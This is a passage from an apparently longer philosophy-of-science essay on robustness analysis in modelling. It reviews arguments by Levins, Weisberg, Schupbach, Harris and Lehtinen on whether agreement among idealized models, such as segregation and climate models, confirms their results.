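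Some critics would reject the whole calculation because they deny that agreement between false models can be evidence about the world, or that working out what a model implies can change a rational person's probabilities.

### From independent lies to robust theorems

In a 1966 paper on population biology, Levins asked whether a result depends on the essentials of a model or on its simplifying assumptions. He proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they agree, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". *A strategy to what end?*, which places that paper in its historical context, interprets the phrase modestly. Robustness, in this interpretation, means confidence that the results of a group of models do not come from an unrealistic assumption in one or more of them. It does not imply that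 the models cover every case.

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober took Levins to be making a bolder claim, that his method could confirm claims without observation. In 1993 they argued that no method can do this. In Weisberg's account of their argument, a modeller may know that at least one of the models is true, know that all of them are false, or not know either way. Agreement guarantees a true result only when at least one model is true. Toy models are all false, so their agreement guarantees nothing, and these are the models for which Levins proposed the method.

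The argument is right about guarantees, but evidence can support a result without guaranteeing it. If there is a 30% chance that at least one model in a set is right about the target, a result on which they all agree is at least 30% likely to be true. However, if "right" means true in every detail, that chance is zero for toy models. Defending the inference therefore requires a weaker standard, such as being right in the respects that matter for the result, which is also what is needed for the premise about unvaried assumptions to hold.

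Levins replied that he had never meant to do without observation. He described the search for robust theorems as finding out "how much we can get away with not knowing" while still understanding the system. In his account, modellers use observation to choose the core and the plausible alternatives to vary, and again to test the predictions. Brown and Robinson's model of sprawl used observation in the first of these ways, since its preferences came from a survey of residents. A model with invented preferences has no support from observation until someone tests its predictions.

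Weisberg agrees with Orzack and Sober that robustness analysis does not itself confirm anything. He thinks it identifies a robust theorem, a conditional claim that links a structure the models share to a result they share. For the housing models, the theorem might be that, other things being equal, a city will segregate if people choose homes by the mix of neighbours and would rather be in a large majority than a small minority. Such a claim is supported by what Weisberg calls low-level confirmation, the evidence that a type of mathematics can represent a type of phenomenon. For instance, ecologists have good reason to trust the logistic equation as a description of populations that grow quickly at first and then level off. They can therefore be nearly certain that if a population is growing this way, the equation will go on predicting its size, and they can treat a mathematical dependence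 as a causal one.

Models of preferences have less of this support. For example, a person at 45° cares how a fixed total is divided under only one of the two formulas for social value orientation, so the formulas cannot both represent that person correctly.

Weisberg also argues that if a sufficiently varied set of models of a phenomenon all contain the shared structure, the real phenomenon very likely contains it too. This is the weakest step in his account. Modellers put the structure into every variant on purpose, so its presence in all of them reflects their choice and doesn't show how people in a real city pick their homes.

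### The assumptions that remain

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni defended robustness analysis for economics in 2010. They distinguish a model's substantive assumptions, which describe the mechanism being studied, from tractability assumptions, which modellers make so that they can solve the model. If a result survives when modellers change the tractability assumptions and keep the substantive ones, it probably does not depend on the particular false tractability assumptions they replaced. Fuller (2025), in *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a match made in heaven?*, notes that many philosophers still share the concern behind this defence, that nobody can tell whether a result comes from a model's realistic assumptions or from an unrealistic one.

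The defence relies on the idea that several independent methods are unlikely to all mislead us. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, traces this idea to a calculation by the philosopher William Wimsatt. If each of *n* methods independently misleads us with probability *p*, the chance that all of them do is *pⁿ*. With five models and *p* = 0.3, that chance is about 0.2%.

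Models with a shared core are not independent in this way. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an assumption common to all five makes them all misleading. Otherwise, each has an independent 12.5% chance of misleading us. Each model's total chance of misleading us is still 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3, but the chance that all five do is now just over 20%. Adding more models can't lower it below 20%.

In 2011 the philosophers Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova objected that modellers never replace all of a model's false assumptions, so the result may depend on one that remains, and that the models are not independent of one another. They concluded that robustness analysis is a way to discover hypotheses, not to confirm them.

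Margherita Harris also argued in 2021 that the independence condition in the 2010 defence is not credible. Under this condition, deriving a result from the core and one auxiliary assumption should not affect how strongly we expect to derive it from the core and another. But both derivations use the core, so success with one should make us more confident of success with the other. In *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, Lehtinen accepts this criticism but argues that robustness can raise confidence in a result without independence. High confidence, however, requires showing that the result does not depend on any of the false assumptions.

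The Bayesian example supports both parts of this position. A pass raises the probability of soundness from 0.40 to 0.53 without assuming that the models are independent, so Odenbaugh and Alexandrova go too far when they deny that robustness can confirm a result. They are right that the assumptions nobody has replaced limit the confirmation, since those assumptions keep the probability from rising above 0.57.

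### Ruling out a rival explanation

Schupbach replaces independence with the requirement that each new test rule out an explanation that the earlier tests had not, and he illustrates this with experiments on pollen. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. The unusual shape of those grains might have caused the motion, so he tried other kinds of pollen. A vital force in living matter might also have caused it, so he tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx. The particles still moved. The experiments were alike in almost every respect, and a flaw in one would have cast doubt on the others, but each was informative because it ruled out another explanation. The physicist Jean Perrin later cited such experiments as support for Einstein's explanation that moving molecules in the liquid push the particles around.

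Schupbach's account makes precise what it means for a test to be able to fail. A new test counts if the favoured explanation leads us to expect the same result again while a rival explanation leads us to expect a different one. Suppose a simulated city becomes segregated, and the rival explanation is that everyone in it has the same tolerance. A test in which tolerance varies from person to person counts against this rival, but a test in which everyone's tolerance is changed to the same new value does not, even if the change is larger.

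Schupbach measures how well a hypothesis *h* explains an outcome *e* by

(P(*h* | *e*) − P(*h* | not *e*)) / (P(*h* | *e*) + P(*h* | not *e*))

which runs from −1 to 1. P(*h* | *e*) is the probability of the hypothesis given the outcome. In the Bayesian example, soundness has a probability of 0.53 after a pass and zero after a failure, so it explains a pass with the maximum score of 1. An artefact of the preferences explains a failure with a score of 0.85. The test therefore discriminates well between these two hypotheses. But an artefact of something never varied also explains a pass with a score of 1, so the test does not discriminate between it and soundness at all.

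Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that the account works for Brown's experiments but fails for many models. Suppose two models of an epidemic both predict that a treatment programme will eradicate a disease. Even if the programme would work in reality, that cannot by itself explain why the models agree, just as a person's weight cannot by itself explain the reading on a scale that might be broken. The favoured explanation has to be that the programme would work and that both models are adequate, not by luck, for finding this out. A rival explanation would be that the prediction depends on an assumption found only in the original model.

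Harris then considers models whose assumptions about the target contradict each other. Preference tests are usually of this kind, because a city cannot have two different distributions of tolerance at once. The modeller can be in one of three states of mind:

- The modeller thinks that the difference matters, so at most one of the models can be adequate. The favoured explanation then has a probability of zero.
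- The modeller thinks that the difference is irrelevant, so the models must give the same result. No rival then predicts a failure.
- The modeller does not know whether the difference matters. Harris argues that this is only uncertainty between the other two states, and so the account fails here too.

The argument about the uncertain modeller does not seem to work. Someone unsure whether preferences matter can give some probability to the hypothesis that they don't matter and both models are adequate, and some to the hypothesis that the result depends on the original preferences. The modeller in the Bayesian example assigns these probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, and a pass favours the first hypothesis over the second. Harris is right that someone already certain that the difference is irrelevant learns nothing from a pass, but such a modeller has little reason to run the test.

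Harris also uses the example of a murder investigation to suggest another reason why agreement might matter. At most one person in a room saw the murder, so people who name the same suspect cannot all be witnesses. Their agreement can still be evidence, because the more people name the same suspect, the more likely it is that the witness is one of them.

Some numbers show how this works. Suppose there are four equally likely suspects and ten people in the room, one of whom is the witness and tells the truth while the others guess at random. If the first *k* people questioned all name the same suspect, the probability that this suspect is guilty is

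*k*/10 + (1 − *k*/10)/4

The probability is about 33% after one matching answer, 63% after five and 100% after ten. But if there is only a 50% chance that the witness is in the room, it is 63% even after ten.

The corresponding claim about models is that the more of them agree, the more likely it is that at least one is adequate. Harris acknowledges that this requires knowing something about which models could be adequate and how well the modeller has sampled them. For preference tests, that means knowing enough about the target population to say that its distribution of preferences is probably among those tested. Testing a thousand distributions chosen for convenience does not establish this.

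### Whether a calculation can be evidence

In *The Epistemic Status of Derivational Robustness* (2025), Brian McLoone, Orzack and Sober object to an earlier step in the inference. Lehtinen reports their objection and replies to it in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* (2026). The objection is that when a result follows from a set of assumptions, the fact that it follows is a logical truth. Standard probability theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a rational person already gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so such a person can't learn anything from a derivation. In the Bayesian example, a rational person would have known from the start whether the result survives each distribution, and would never have given a pass a probability of 0.76.

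McLoone and his co-authors invite non-standard approaches to probability, and Lehtinen offers one for people who are not logically omniscient. Under this approach, modellers who derive a result from a new combination of assumptions should become more confident that each of those assumptions is needed for the result. When they derive it without some assumption, they should become less confident that this assumption is needed. If the assumption was in the set they had previously derived the result from, they can conclude that it is not needed.

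Suppose a housing model assumes that people choose homes by the mix of neighbours, that everyone has the same tolerance, and that people move to the nearest acceptable home. The modelled city segregates, and it still segregates when the modeller varies tolerance from person to person. Uniform tolerance was therefore not needed, and both the choice of neighbours and the moving rule become more likely explanations for the segregation. Similarly, the pass in the Bayesian example made it more likely that the result was sound, but also more likely that it was an artefact of an assumption the test didn't vary.

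Lehtinen adds that there must have been a serious possibility that the dropped assumption produced the result. Suppose the modeller had given a probability of only 0.02 to the result being an artefact of the preferences, 0.56 to its being sound, and 0.42 to its being an artefact of something the test did not vary. A pass would then raise the probability of soundness only from 0.56 to 0.57.

Lehtinen makes a similar point against Schupbach, whose formal conditions make a further success almost certain if the favoured hypothesis is true. He argues that modellers could be that sure only if they already expected the changed assumption to be irrelevant. This objection is weaker against the Bayesian example. In that example, a sound result is certain to pass, but the modeller doesn't know whether the result is sound, so the overall chance of a pass is 0.76 and the outcome is informative.

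Applying the rules gives what Lehtinen calls non-empirical confirmation. The modeller becomes more confident that the core leads to the result, but learns nothing new about the target. Lehtinen accepts Orzack and Sober's point that robustness does not strengthen direct evidence for a result. In *Allocating Confirmation with Derivational Robustness* (2016), he had already argued that robustness can still affect confirmation through indirect evidence, because a model usually has several results and data may support some of them.

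His main example is climate models, which reproduce past temperatures and predict future ones. If robustness shows that both results depend on the same core assumptions, measurements of past temperatures also support the prediction. The same reasoning could apply to a model of a town that implies both that people who love scenery live further out and that a new road will increase sprawl. A survey of where people live now can test the first result. If the survey confirms it, and both results survive the same changes of preference, the survey also gives some support to the forecast about the road. The survey would not support the forecast if the forecast depended on an assumption about land prices that the first result doesn't need.

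McLoone objects in another paper that a core combined with a false assumption has a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Lehtinen replies that by this standard nobody could confirm an idealized model. He adds that modellers often have good reason to think an assumption irrelevant before anyone has replaced it. He presents his account as a preliminary outline and expects the support from robustness to be modest at best.

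The objection from logical omniscience shows that standard probability theory can't describe what modellers learn from a derivation, not that they learn nothing. Readers learned something from the correction of Bruch and Mare's simulations, for example, that a logically omniscient person would already have known.

Philosophers still disagree about how different models are from experiments. Dethier argues that agreement among models confirms a hypothesis under the same conditions as agreement among experiments, because confirmation theory treats all sources of evidence alike. Lehtinen thinks there is at least one difference, since repeating an experiment can be worthwhile even if nothing has changed, whereas deriving the same result again from the same assumptions adds nothing. Simulations with random elements fall in between, because a second run with new random numbers can show that the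 first result was a fluke, but it still provides no observation of the target.

### What a failed test can teach

A failed test can change a modeller's mind more than a pass. In the Bayesian example, a pass raises the probability of soundness from 0.40 to 0.53, and a failure lowers it to zero. Weighted by their probabilities, the possible changes must average to zero, because a modeller who expected to move in one direction should have done so before running the test. The less likely outcome therefore produces the larger change, and here a failure has a probability of only 0.24. In practice a failure is rarely this decisive, because a bug or a chance fluctuation can make a sound result fail. If that happened 5% of the time, both to sound results and to artefacts of something the test never varied, a failure would lower the probability of soundness to 0.07.

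A failure can also help the modeller identify the assumption a result depends on. When a result survives a change in eight assumptions, the modeller learns that the original versions of all eight were unnecessary, but not what produces the result. When the result fails, at least one of the eight matters. If only one does, the modeller can find it in three more tests by changing four of the assumptions, checking whether the result fails, and continuing to halve the list of candidates. The search takes longer when two changes matter only in combination. Ryan O'Loughlin makes a related point about climate models, which differ in so many ways at once that comparing them rarely rules out a specific explanation.

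A result can gain support by disappearing when its proposed cause is removed. Climate scientists run their models without the rise in carbon dioxide to check that the observed warming of about 1°C does not appear. If it did, the rise in carbon dioxide would not be needed to explain it. Pancs and Vriend's random placement serves the same purpose, since it shows that the large blocks do not appear without preferences about neighbours. Lehtinen points out that surviving a change can therefore count against an explanation. If a city also segregated when nobody cared about their neighbours, a modeller should become less confident that preferences about neighbours explain segregation. He also notes that racism in city planning could be enough to segregate a city, so the preferences in Schelling's model might be sufficient for segregation without being its only cause.

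Tests may also disagree because they are about different things. Thompson (2026), in *William Wimsatt, Donald Campbell, and the Idea of Robustness*, describes two illusions of robustness. In the first, methods that seem independent share an error, and in the second, researchers wrongly believe that their methods concern the same phenomenon. The patience score in the Global Preferences Survey and the World Values Survey item on thrift, which barely correlate across countries, may be an example of the second. If a result held with both, a modeller might wrongly think that it had passed two tests of the same preference. If it held with only one, the modeller would have a reason to ask what each measures.

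The philosopher Jacob Stegenga argues that robustness is little use when methods disagree, because scientists have no agreed rule for combining conflicting results. Thompson replies that Wimsatt's procedure includes explaining such disagreements. Modellers can learn a result's limits only by finding conditions in which it fails, so a series of passed tests leaves those limits unknown.

The modeller can use those limits to decide what to measure. On a board, segregation depended on whether people preferred a large majority to a small minority or liked both equally, and a survey can help establish which is true of a particular city's residents. Suppose the survey makes it 90% likely that they prefer the majority. Suppose also that the assumptions that were never varied are still as doubtful as in the Bayesian example, so that the result holds with probability 0.57 in a city whose residents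 have that preference. The result then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.57, or about 0.51, in the surveyed city. A pass would have given 0.53, but the modeller would not have learned from it what to ask residents of the next city.
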